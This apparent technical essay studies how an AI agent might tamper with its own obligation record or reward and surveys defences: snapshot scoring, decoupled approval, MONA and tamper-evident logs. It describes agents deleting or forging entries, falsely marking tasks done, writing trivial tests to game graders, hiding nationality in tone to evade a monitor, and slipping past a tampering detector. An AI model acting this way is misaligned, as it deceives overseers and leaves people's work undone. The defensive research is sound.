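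Changing the record could also give the agent information. Everitt and colleagues warn that a TI-considering agent may have a reason to modify its reward function because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. The purchasing agent could mark the coffee contract as cancelled and see whether the office manager objects. If she says nothing, the agent learns that she probably isn't checking.

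The designer has more control over whether the reward is state-based. A script that counts the open lines in Friday's file violates this assumption, because the reward depends on Friday's list. A script that checks whether the lab manager has the quotes that Monday's list required satisfies the assumption.

### The snapshot rule

For an agent that works in episodes, the theory suggests that the harness should copy the record before the agent's first action. The scorer should then work from that copy, adding only the changes that authorised people make during the episode. The agent can still edit its working file, but its edits don't affect the obligations it is scored against.

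This moves current-reward-function optimisation from the agent's planning into the scorer, which helps because a language model usually has no explicit reward function to plan with. The snapshot also stays fixed for the whole episode, whereas Θₖ changes as k advances. If the coffee entry disappears on Wednesday for any reason, an agent that optimises its current reward function will ignore the contract from then on, but a scorer with Monday's snapshot will still count it.

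The safest time to copy the record is before the model receives its first prompt. If the harness copies it later, an agent that starts the week by tidying its files could already have removed an entry.

Without the authorised changes, the agent would be scored on a coffee contract that the office manager no longer wants, and would have an incentive to ignore her message saying so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which studies AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, calls a similar problem "reward lock-in". In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If Bob likes such content at the start and the system maximises reward according to his initial preferences, its best policy is to keep showing it to him, and to win him back if he loses interest.

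Scoring a system by a person's final preferences is worse in a different way, because the system can earn reward by changing those preferences. A script that scores the purchasing agent by Friday's file has the same flaw. As a compromise, the snapshot rule starts from Monday's list and lets creditors change it.

The scorer should accept a release only from the creditor or someone else with the right to give it, and only through a channel that the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent could remove an obligation from the scorer's list by forging a release, as easily as it could delete one from the file. Wei and colleagues' models often recorded releases from people who had no right to give them, so the scorer shouldn't accept the agent's own note as proof of a release.

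The table below shows the effect on the purchasing agent's totals under the penalty rule. In the middle column, the scorer uses Monday's list but accepts the agent's "done" marks. In the last column, it uses the same list but checks completion against outside evidence.

| What the agent does | Friday's file | Monday's list, agent's marks | Monday's list, outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours the three cheapest, leaves two open | −10 | −10 | −10 |
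| Deletes the two costliest, honours the rest | −5 | −11 | −11 |
| Deletes all five | −2.5 | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Falsely marks all five as discharged | −2.5 | −2.5 | −17.5 |

With the snapshot, deleting an obligation no longer raises the agent's score. But if the scorer still accepts the agent's marks, forging a discharge raises the score as much as before, so training would favour forgery instead of deletion. Honest behaviour scores highest only in the last column.

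### Earlier damage and new promises

A snapshot can't restore an entry that was already missing when the harness made the copy. If the agent deletes the coffee contract in week four, week five's snapshot won't include it. The week-four score doesn't reward the deletion, but selection over several weeks might.

The scorer can avoid this by keeping its own list instead of copying the agent's file each Monday. It would take last Monday's list, add new obligations from authorised sources, and remove those that good evidence shows were discharged or released. Then damage to the agent's file never reaches the list used for scoring. But the agent in the next episode may still read the damaged file and fail to do work it doesn't know about, so the harness should load the agent's obligations from the scorer's list too.

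Promises the agent makes during the episode are a harder problem. On Tuesday, the agent might tell a technician that it will find a cheaper supplier of gloves by Thursday. Monday's snapshot doesn't contain this promise, so if the scorer ignores the agent's entries, it won't penalize the agent for breaking the promise. But if the scorer counts every entry the agent adds, and the scoring rule gives a bonus for each discharged obligation, the agent can raise its score by inventing obligations.

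A designer could let the agent's new entries lower its score but never raise it. That would remove the incentive to invent obligations, but also give the agent a reason not to record real ones. The scorer therefore needs another source of evidence for the promise to the technician, such as the conversation in which the agent made it.

### Rewarding the agent for what it believes

Belief-based rewards might deter agents from falsely recording obligations as met. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's reward should depend on what it believes about the world, rather than directly on what it observes. An agent that types "three quotes sent" without sending any still believes that the lab manager has no quotes, so it gets no reward for the false entry.

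Everitt and colleagues show that this can work in the gridworld with fake diamonds. The agent starts with a clear view, and if it adds one fake object too many, all the fakes vanish and the view clears again. A model trained to predict future observations will therefore predict better if it tracks where the real diamonds are, even while fake ones cover the agent's view.

The method fails across episodes when the obligation record is the only evidence of the promise, because a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises. Next Monday's agent starts with no memory of the previous week, reads the false entry "three quotes sent", and believes it. A reward based on that belief will count the quotes as sent. If the previous agent deleted the entry instead, the new one has no belief about the quotes. The agent can correct for the tampering only if it sees other evidence that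 contradicts the record, such as a reminder from the lab manager or a folder of sent emails with no quotes in it.

The scorer also has to read the belief correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that are both 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. A team that keeps updating its language model would have to check after each update that it was still reading the model's internal states correctly.

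Rewarding an agent for saying it kept its promises gives it direct control over its reward, although asking the agent is much easier than checking the record. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested something close to this by training two small language models on three tasks and having them grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an external grader, the reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

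In another condition, the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward. On summaries, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Even without the incentive, the model greatly overrated its work. A purchasing agent might likewise sincerely report that it had kept promises it had broken.

Another option is to base the reward on the full history of what the agent did and saw. Everitt and colleagues prove that a history-based reward function can avoid reward-input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, but a designer who already knew the policy could just program it. A simpler version of the idea is still useful. If the script has a log of the agent's tool calls and finds no email with quotes in it, it can reject the "done" mark. This works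 only if the log is complete and the agent can't edit it.

### Counterfactual reward functions

The snapshot rule lets creditors change what the agent owes, which gives the agent an incentive to influence them. The agent could write to all five on Monday to ask whether they still need its help. Some would politely say no, and each release would be genuine and save the agent a penalty of 3.

A counterfactual reward function deals with this by scoring the results of the agent's real actions with the reward function that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the gridworld, that policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the weights can predict that diamonds would then earn reward, so it gathers diamonds.

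For the purchasing agent, the harmless policy might be to answer messages and write down requests without suggesting any changes. If the office manager would still have wanted the coffee contract under that policy, the scorer ignores a release the agent talked her into.

But it would also ignore some releases that it should accept. Perhaps the agent learns that the supplier will renew the old contract on better terms and tells the office manager, who sensibly decides she doesn't need a new one. She would never have heard the news under the harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore a real update that wouldn't have occurred under the safe policy. Similarly, if the harmless policy never makes new promises, the counterfactual list will omit every promise the agent really made that week.

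Carroll and colleagues found a related weakness in judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it. A system judged this way can't get credit for helping people improve their preferences. They compared eight objectives, and each could either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. In some of their examples, a system following the most cautious objectives could only do nothing.

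Counterfactual scoring also requires predicting accurately how everyone in the office would have behaved, while a snapshot requires only a copy of a file. It seems more sensible to use the snapshot by default and check the releases where the agent raised the subject first. A person could ask the office manager what the agent told her and whether it was true.

Everitt and colleagues also describe "direct learning", in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats what users tell it as evidence of what that reward is. Such an agent would treat the entries in an obligation record as evidence of what it really owes. Deleting an entry would gain it nothing, because the obligation would stay the same. It would want to influence the evidence only by making it more informative, for example by asking the lab manager what they had agreed, although it might pester her with questions.

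The designer would have to specify in advance how entries relate to real obligations, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relationship from data. If the designer assumes that every entry was made honestly, the agent will misread a file that an earlier episode has altered. It may also treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

### Removing the path from the objective

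Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a general method that covers several of these remedies. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They train the agent on the effect its actions have on reward through every path that avoids the delicate part. To calculate this effect, they set the delicate part to a default value that doesn't depend on the action the agent is choosing.

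In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream is mostly gone by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

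Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by accident. The agent then uses the short way, since the person is no longer on it. They say this is often what designers would want, because the agent is responding to the world as it now is. Designers usually wouldn't want this with obligations. An agent that finds the coffee entry already missing would ignore the contract, even though it had no incentive to delete the entry and the office manager is still owed the work.

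The simplest default value is the delicate state as it stands when the agent decides. The paper classes current-reward-function optimisation as a method that uses this default, and the snapshot rule uses it too. A designer could instead derive the default from a rule for how the state normally changes, or from a prediction of how it would change under a trusted policy. Counterfactual reward functions use such a prediction, and decoupled approval, which asks for approval of a different action from the one the agent takes, is closely related.

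Farquhar and colleagues compared these three options in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation, with readers' interests as the delicate state. All three slowed the change in those interests by similar amounts, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. Predicting the effect of a trusted policy worked slightly better than the simpler options. These results are mildly encouraging for snapshots, but the researchers recommend a fixed state only where the designer expects relatively little change. If a list gained and lost entries every day, Monday's copy would soon be out of date, which is another reason to add authorised changes as they come in.

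The method is easy to apply to the path from the file to the script, because the designer can run the script on the copy. It is much harder to apply to the path through the lab manager's reminders, because the designer would have to estimate how many reminders the manager would have sent if the agent had left the deadline alone. The paper notes that experiments alone generally can't identify such effects over more than one step, though a simulation can. A designer who trains the agent in a simulated office could therefore cut this path too, but one who trains it on real colleagues probably couldn't.

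Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the delicate state is safe. In the news simulation, readers' interests continued to change under path-specific objectives, and even random recommendations changed them to some extent, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only when the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to do harm. A text file that a language model condenses every week may not be stable, since the model can carelessly drop an obligation without any incentive to do so. And if the agent's reward doesn't depend on the file at all, the agent has no incentive to repair the loss.

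## Collecting approval separately from the action taken

The snapshot rule works when a script computes the reward from a file that the designer can copy. When a person or another model judges the agent's work, the agent can influence many other things that the judge reads. In decoupled approval, a training method for this situation, the judge scores an action that the agent samples separately from the one it carries out. An action that distorts the judge's scores is therefore no more likely than any other to receive a distorted score.

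### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe the problem as a corrupt-feedback decision process. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward an agent receives is always the true one. In the corrupt-feedback version, each step runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k, which asks about some action.
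2. The feedback provider answers with the true feedback, δ(s, k).
3. The world moves to a new state, s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

The corruption depends on the new state, so the agent's action can change the feedback. For the purchasing agent, the state includes the obligation file, and a query might be "negotiate the coffee contract". The true feedback is the score a fully informed judge would give, and c represents the effect of a missing entry on that score. The designer can choose δ but not c, which depends on the office.

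The earlier distinction between changing the reward function and changing its inputs matters less here. Kumar and colleagues point out that corrupting a function is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step if the agent observes the same feedback either way. An edited deadline and a false "done" mark can therefore both be part of c.

### Why the method needs an assumption

Learning is impossible if c can be anything. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a similar process in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

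The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state worth x in one is worth 1 − x in the other, and the second environment's corruption function changes each reward r to 1 − r before applying the first one's corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so doing well in one requires doing badly in the other. Similarly, if the judge keeps giving the purchasing agent high scores for ignoring the coffee contract, the agent can't tell from the scores alone whether the office manager released it from the contract or the contract's entry went missing.

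An agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt can still fail. Everitt and colleagues (2017) considered an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. They constructed environments with at most two corrupt states where it does as badly as an agent that maximises observed reward. When 100 states could be corrupt, both agents can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run. This is partly because a standard agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a corrupt state's high reward. They call methods that let an agent learn about one state while it is in another "decoupled".

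### Sampling the action and the query separately

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of this idea to approval. Approval is a score that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the approval for the present step. This approach assumes a judge who knows the environment well enough to score actions accurately.

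Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a in state s, and let θ be the policy's parameters. One step of training then goes like this:

1. The agent observes s.
2. It samples an action a from π and carries it out.
3. It samples a query k from the same π, independently of a.
4. The world moves to s′, and the agent receives a possibly corrupted score d for k.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy: θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s).

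α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes k more likely. A high score makes the agent more likely to choose the action it asked about, whatever it did in the meantime. If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary approval training.

A judge could achieve a similar effect by scoring each action before the agent carries it out, when the action can't have damaged anything. Uesato and colleagues call this impractical, because a person would have to give a score before every step. The delay may be tolerable if the judge is a model, although the model would still see any damage from earlier steps.

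The guarantee for decoupled approval depends on the corruption adding the same amount to every query, so that d = δ(s, k) + c(s′). That amount can depend on what the agent did, because the action affects s′, but it can't depend on what the agent asked. The expected update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, and a is independent of k. The second factor is the sum over all queries of π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s), which equals the sum of ∇π(k | s). These gradients sum to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The remaining update is exactly the one the agent would get from uncorrupted approval. In ordinary approval training, k is the same as a, so the corruption varies with the action being scored and the term can't be split this way.

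Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The judge scores the first 1 and the second 0, but taking the second adds 10 to the next score. Under ordinary approval, the agent observes scores of 1 and 10, so it learns to prefer the wrong action. Under decoupled approval, an agent that takes each action half the time sees an average of 5 added to the score of whichever action it asks about. The averages are 6 and 5, so the right action still scores 1 higher. In 100 runs from random starting points, decoupled policy-gradient training led the agent to choose the right action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while ordinary approval training did so in none.

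A Q-learning version, which keeps a running score for each action, needs a correction. When the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so inflated scores accumulate on that query. This happens even though the agent samples the action and the query independently at every step. The correction gives larger updates to rare queries. It raised the share of runs that favoured the right action, by the same measure, from 15% to 98%. A team that averaged several months of approval scores by type of action could introduce the same bias.

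### The REALab experiments

The 2020 experiments took place in REALab, a set of simulated 3D worlds with no secure reward channel. All feedback reaches the agent through "registers", which are physical objects that the agent can push. A typical register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them stores a number. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other also corrupts every reading after that.

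In the main task, each small apple earns a reward of 1. A large apple behind a locked door earns 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The judge was a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards, and its scores did not account for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

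| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

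The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled policy-gradient training matched that rate with little loss of return. However, most of the drop in tampering came from replacing long-term reward with step-by-step approval. That change alone cut the rate from 78% to 18%, because the agents no longer went out of their way to reach a register.

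Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered only when the route to the apples led them to a register. This is worrying for obligation records, because the purchasing agent has to open its file to do its job. Kumar and colleagues make the more general point that accidental tampering is hard to avoid when the feedback mechanism is made up of things the agent must handle for its task. Decoupling may therefore matter more in an office than it did in the room with the apples.

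The tampering detector shows the risk of relying on penalties alone. It detected every case of tampering by a previously unseen standard agent. But when Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent against it, the agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without triggering the detector.

The researchers also generated 1,000 small random environments. Decoupled policy-gradient training earned at least 80% of the judge's return in all of them, while training with ordinary approval did so in only 35%. In a second 3D task, where the judge had learned to avoid tampering, both policy-gradient methods tampered in 1% of episodes, so decoupling brought no visible benefit.

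These results are good evidence that the method can work with neural networks, but not that it works for today's office agents. The main results average only two training runs per method, each run took roughly 100 million steps, and the judge was a program instead of a person. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues addressed the wider problem for language models with MONA, and they describe decoupled approval as a similar approach that makes stronger assumptions.

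### What happens when the entry is missing

The main assumption is harder to meet with obligation records. Suppose the judge reads the purchasing agent's file and then scores what the agent does about the coffee contract. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Query | Score with the entry present | Score with the entry missing | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour the contract | 1 | 0 | −1 |
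| Ignore it and place new orders | −1 | 2 | +3 |
| Delete the entry | −2 | 2 | +4 |

With the entry missing, negotiating for coffee looks like wasted effort, placing new orders looks like good work, and deleting the entry looks like harmless tidying. The scores shift by different amounts for different queries, so the theorem doesn't apply. Uesato and colleagues admit that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, and that it fails when there are "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. Deleting the entry is such an action, since it raises its own score more than that of any other action.

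Under ordinary approval, the judge scores each action after the agent has taken it. Honouring the contract earns 1, and ignoring it earns −1 because the judge can still read the entry. Deleting the entry earns 2 because the judge then reads a file that no longer mentions coffee. Training therefore teaches the agent to delete the entry.

Now suppose that training uses decoupled approval and that the harness restores the entry after every step. If the policy deletes with probability q, the judge reads a damaged file in a fraction q of steps, whichever query it is scoring. The average scores are:

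| Probability of deletion | Honour | Ignore | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 − q | 3q − 1 | 4q − 2 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Honouring the contract scores highest as long as q is below one half. An agent that rarely deletes anything at the start of training would therefore learn to keep its promise, even though the theorem's assumption is false. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggested that the method might still work if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough. Above one half, ignoring the contract scores highest. Deletion scores less than ignoring unless q is exactly 1, so the agent would learn to neglect the contract rather than tamper with it, but the office manager's contract would still go unfulfilled.

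The result is worse if nobody restores the entry. In REALab, lasting corruption did little harm to approval agents, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. A lasting deletion does change it, because from the next step on, the judge scores honouring the obligation at 0 and ignoring it at 2, whatever the agent does. Separate sampling can't help, because the judge reads the same damaged file for every query. Even with a 5% chance of deletion per step, the entry is more likely than not to be gone after 14 steps. The judge will also approve neglect if a bug in the harness deletes the entry.

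The judge therefore needs a copy of the record that the agent can't change. With that copy, the scores stay at 1, −1 and −2, and even ordinary approval teaches the agent to honour the contract. Decoupling is still useful for other kinds of influence. For example, the agent might write the judge a cheerful weekly summary that raises every score by about the same amount, which is close to the kind of corruption the theorem covers.

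Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper also gives a more general condition for learning despite corruption. Suppose at most m states can give false readings. An agent can still learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2m states. In the second case, most of the readings must be correct. A protected copy corresponds to the safe state. Without one, a designer could compare several records. Three would be enough if the agent could corrupt only one of them and the other two were complete.

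### Crediting each step only with its own approval

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", relies on the fact that deleting an entry usually pays off later. The method leaves later rewards out of the sum and chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forward-looking approval. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

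Suppose the purchasing agent deletes the coffee entry on Tuesday, which takes 0.5 units of effort and avoids a penalty of 3 on Friday. Ordinary training credits the deletion with a net gain of 2.5. Under MONA, the deletion earns −0.5 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it, so training will reinforce it only if the overseer approves.

This works only if the deletion and the resulting reward fall in different steps. If the designer treats the whole week as one step, Friday's score is part of that step's reward, so the agent is still rewarded for the deletion. The same happens if a script recalculates the score after every tool call, because the agent would see its score rise immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For an obligation record, a sensible step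 might be one tool call, with the score computed only at the end of the week.

The overseer could also approve a deletion by mistake. An agent might propose to tidy up old entries, which sounds useful, and remove the coffee contract along with ten finished errands. If the overseer reads the agent's file after the deletion, it faces the same problem as the judge in the illustration and may give the deletion a score of 2, so MONA also needs a protected copy.

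The approval also mustn't depend on results, or the incentive returns, as it did when the office manager waited for week five before grading week four. Farquhar and colleagues found this in an experiment where a frozen model finished the task after the agent's first step. They based the approval for that step on the outcome, and the agent learned to steer the frozen model.

### How MONA performed

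Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent earned less reward in training but did much better on proper tests it hadn't seen.

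Similarly, an agent that records its own promises can write down ones that are easy to keep and then keep them, and every entry will be true.

In another setting, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing similar finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

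This suggests a way of tampering that an audit could easily miss. A purchasing agent might leave the coffee entry in place and write nothing false in it, but word it so unenthusiastically that the agent in the next episode puts the task off.

The closest match to record tampering was a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, just as deleting the coffee entry earns none on Tuesday.

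The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task, but even with heavy noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

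In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as teaching the task from scratch. This is encouraging, since a language model may already have bad habits that its new incentives didn't cause. But the network was small and the overseer's approval was ideal, so the result is weak evidence about a large model with an ordinary overseer.

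The researchers also made cheating harder by requiring two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it took, the more future steps training could optimize over before the agent started cheating. Deleting a line from a file takes one command, so an agent with an unprotected record probably has to be trained over very few future steps to keep it from tampering.

### The cost in performance

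An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work but that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts later recognised the move as brilliant, but they first took it for a blunder, so an overseer scoring it at the time would probably have discouraged it. In theory, the loss is limited if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting state. The MONA agent then gets at least as much reward as the expert, though it may get less than an agent with ordinary training.

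The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a designer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. An unprotected obligation record could be such a case, because a deletion may remove the only evidence of the failure.

MONA would probably hinder some of the purchasing agent's tasks more than others. An overseer can easily see why sending three quotes to the lab manager is useful, so MONA should do little harm there. It would be more of a handicap in placing new orders, where the agent might otherwise discover an odd but effective way of timing purchases. A designer could recover some of the lost performance by extending the training horizon to several steps, but once the horizon includes Friday's score, the agent is again rewarded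 for deleting the coffee entry.

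## Choosing where the record is kept and who can write to it

The snapshot rule, decoupled approval and MONA all need a copy of the record that the agent can't change. The safety of that copy depends on where it is kept and who can write to it. A designer can choose anything from a plain text file to signed copies held by every creditor. Most of the stronger options make tampering detectable but not impossible.

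### A file, and a file that can only grow

The weakest choice is the purchasing agent's current one, a file that it can open, rewrite and save. Even if the system prompt forbids changes to old entries, the agent's file permissions still allow them. Access checks inside the agent software may not help much either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents that run on the user's own computer. All four enforced file access and processed input at the same privilege level, so anything that subverts the input processing can probably get past the file checks too.

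An operating system can enforce a stricter rule from outside. On Linux, an administrator can mark a file as append-only, which lets ordinary programs add lines but not overwrite, rename or delete the file. If the purchasing agent runs under an ordinary account, it then can't change or remove the coffee entry. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of agents' actions whose guarantees have a similar limit. They hold against an agent without special privileges, but not against anyone with root access, who can stop the logging program and rebuild the stored data.

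Append-only permission protects the old entries, but the agent can still change what the list means by adding new ones. Programs usually let later entries override earlier ones, so an agent that can't edit the deadline for the centrifuge quotes can append "deadline moved to the end of next quarter". A person reading the file would see both deadlines, but Friday's script would use the new one. The agent could also append a false release, or enough trivial promises to push the coffee contract out of the eight entries that a harness like *OfficeTown*'s loads. The designer therefore still needs a rule about who may append which kind of entry.

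Hardware can protect records better than permissions can. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, which takes a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A printer may be practical for an agent that makes only a handful of promises a week.

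### Hash chains

Cryptography can show that somebody has changed a record. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of the common function SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used hash functions to link documents in a sequence, so that nobody could later slip in a document with a false date. In its simplest form, the chain is

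hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), with h₀ = 0

where eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Schneier and Kelsey's version hashes the encrypted entry instead of the plain one, so that a checker can verify the chain without reading what it says.

Suppose the purchasing agent's file holds three entries. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

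| Entry | Stored hash | Hash after "three" becomes "one" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Return the faulty chair | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. Get three quotes for the centrifuge | 92c7 | d03e |
| 3. Negotiate a new coffee contract | 6be8 | 17b5 |

If the agent changes "three quotes" to "one quote", a checker who recomputes the chain gets d03e where the file has 92c7. The agent could replace 92c7 with d03e, but the hash of the coffee entry would then be wrong, because it depends on the previous hash. If the agent replaces that as well, the checker finds no mismatch. This takes two short calculations with three entries, and a computer could do it in a moment with three thousand.

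An agent can remove the newest entry without calculating any hashes. If it deletes the coffee line along with its hash, the two remaining entries have the hashes 4f1a and 92c7, and both are still correct. A valid chain stays valid when its last entries are removed, so a shortened log looks like one that was never longer. Anyone who controls both the log and the verifier can also rewrite the log from any point onwards. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) acknowledges both weaknesses in the log of its screening tool for genome-editing plans.

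Schneier and Kelsey make rewriting harder with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same key, A₀. For each entry, the logger uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the chain's latest hash. It then replaces the key with the key's hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys the old key. Hashes can't be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 50 can't work out the earlier keys or forge replacements for the first 50 entries. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine still has A₀ and will detect the deletion when it next examines the log.

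To finish a log, the machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key. After that, an intruder can't shorten the log and write a new closing entry, because the key for that position no longer exists on the machine. A harness could close the purchasing agent's log every Friday, so the agent in Monday's episode would have no key to rewrite the earlier entries. But the scheme can't protect entries made after an intruder takes over, and the purchasing agent is in the intruder's position from the start of each week, so software that the agent can't control has to hold the current key.

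### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain, someone has to read through all of it. A Merkle tree reduces the work by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, and so on until only one hash is left. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, this top hash, or root, is

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

Changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, as Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

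An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose the lab manager has kept the root and wants to check that her entry, the second of four, is still there. The logger sends her the entry, the hash a, and the combined hash H(c ‖ d). She hashes the entry, hashes a together with the result, then hashes that together with H(c ‖ d), and compares the final hash with the root she kept. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A tree of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes.

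A consistency proof shows that an earlier list is the unchanged beginning of a later one. If the list had two entries on Monday, its root was H(a ‖ b). By Friday it has four, and the logger sends the lab manager H(c ‖ d). She appends this to Monday's root, hashes the result and compares that hash with Friday's root. If they match, the first two entries haven't changed. An agent that had deleted one of them couldn't find a value to send her that would make the hashes match.

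Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* showed how an untrusted logger can produce both kinds of proof as its log grows. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that an event was present, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. Public logs of the certificates that authenticate websites use the same structure. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification for these logs, anyone with a log's signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't produce one, that is evidence that it has gone wrong.

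A Merkle tree offers no more protection than a chain if one party controls the whole store, because that party can rebuild the tree. An office file with a few hundred entries doesn't need a tree's speed either. The better reason to use a tree there is privacy, because the lab manager can check her own entry against the root without reading what the agent has promised anyone else.

### A hash and a count in someone else's hands

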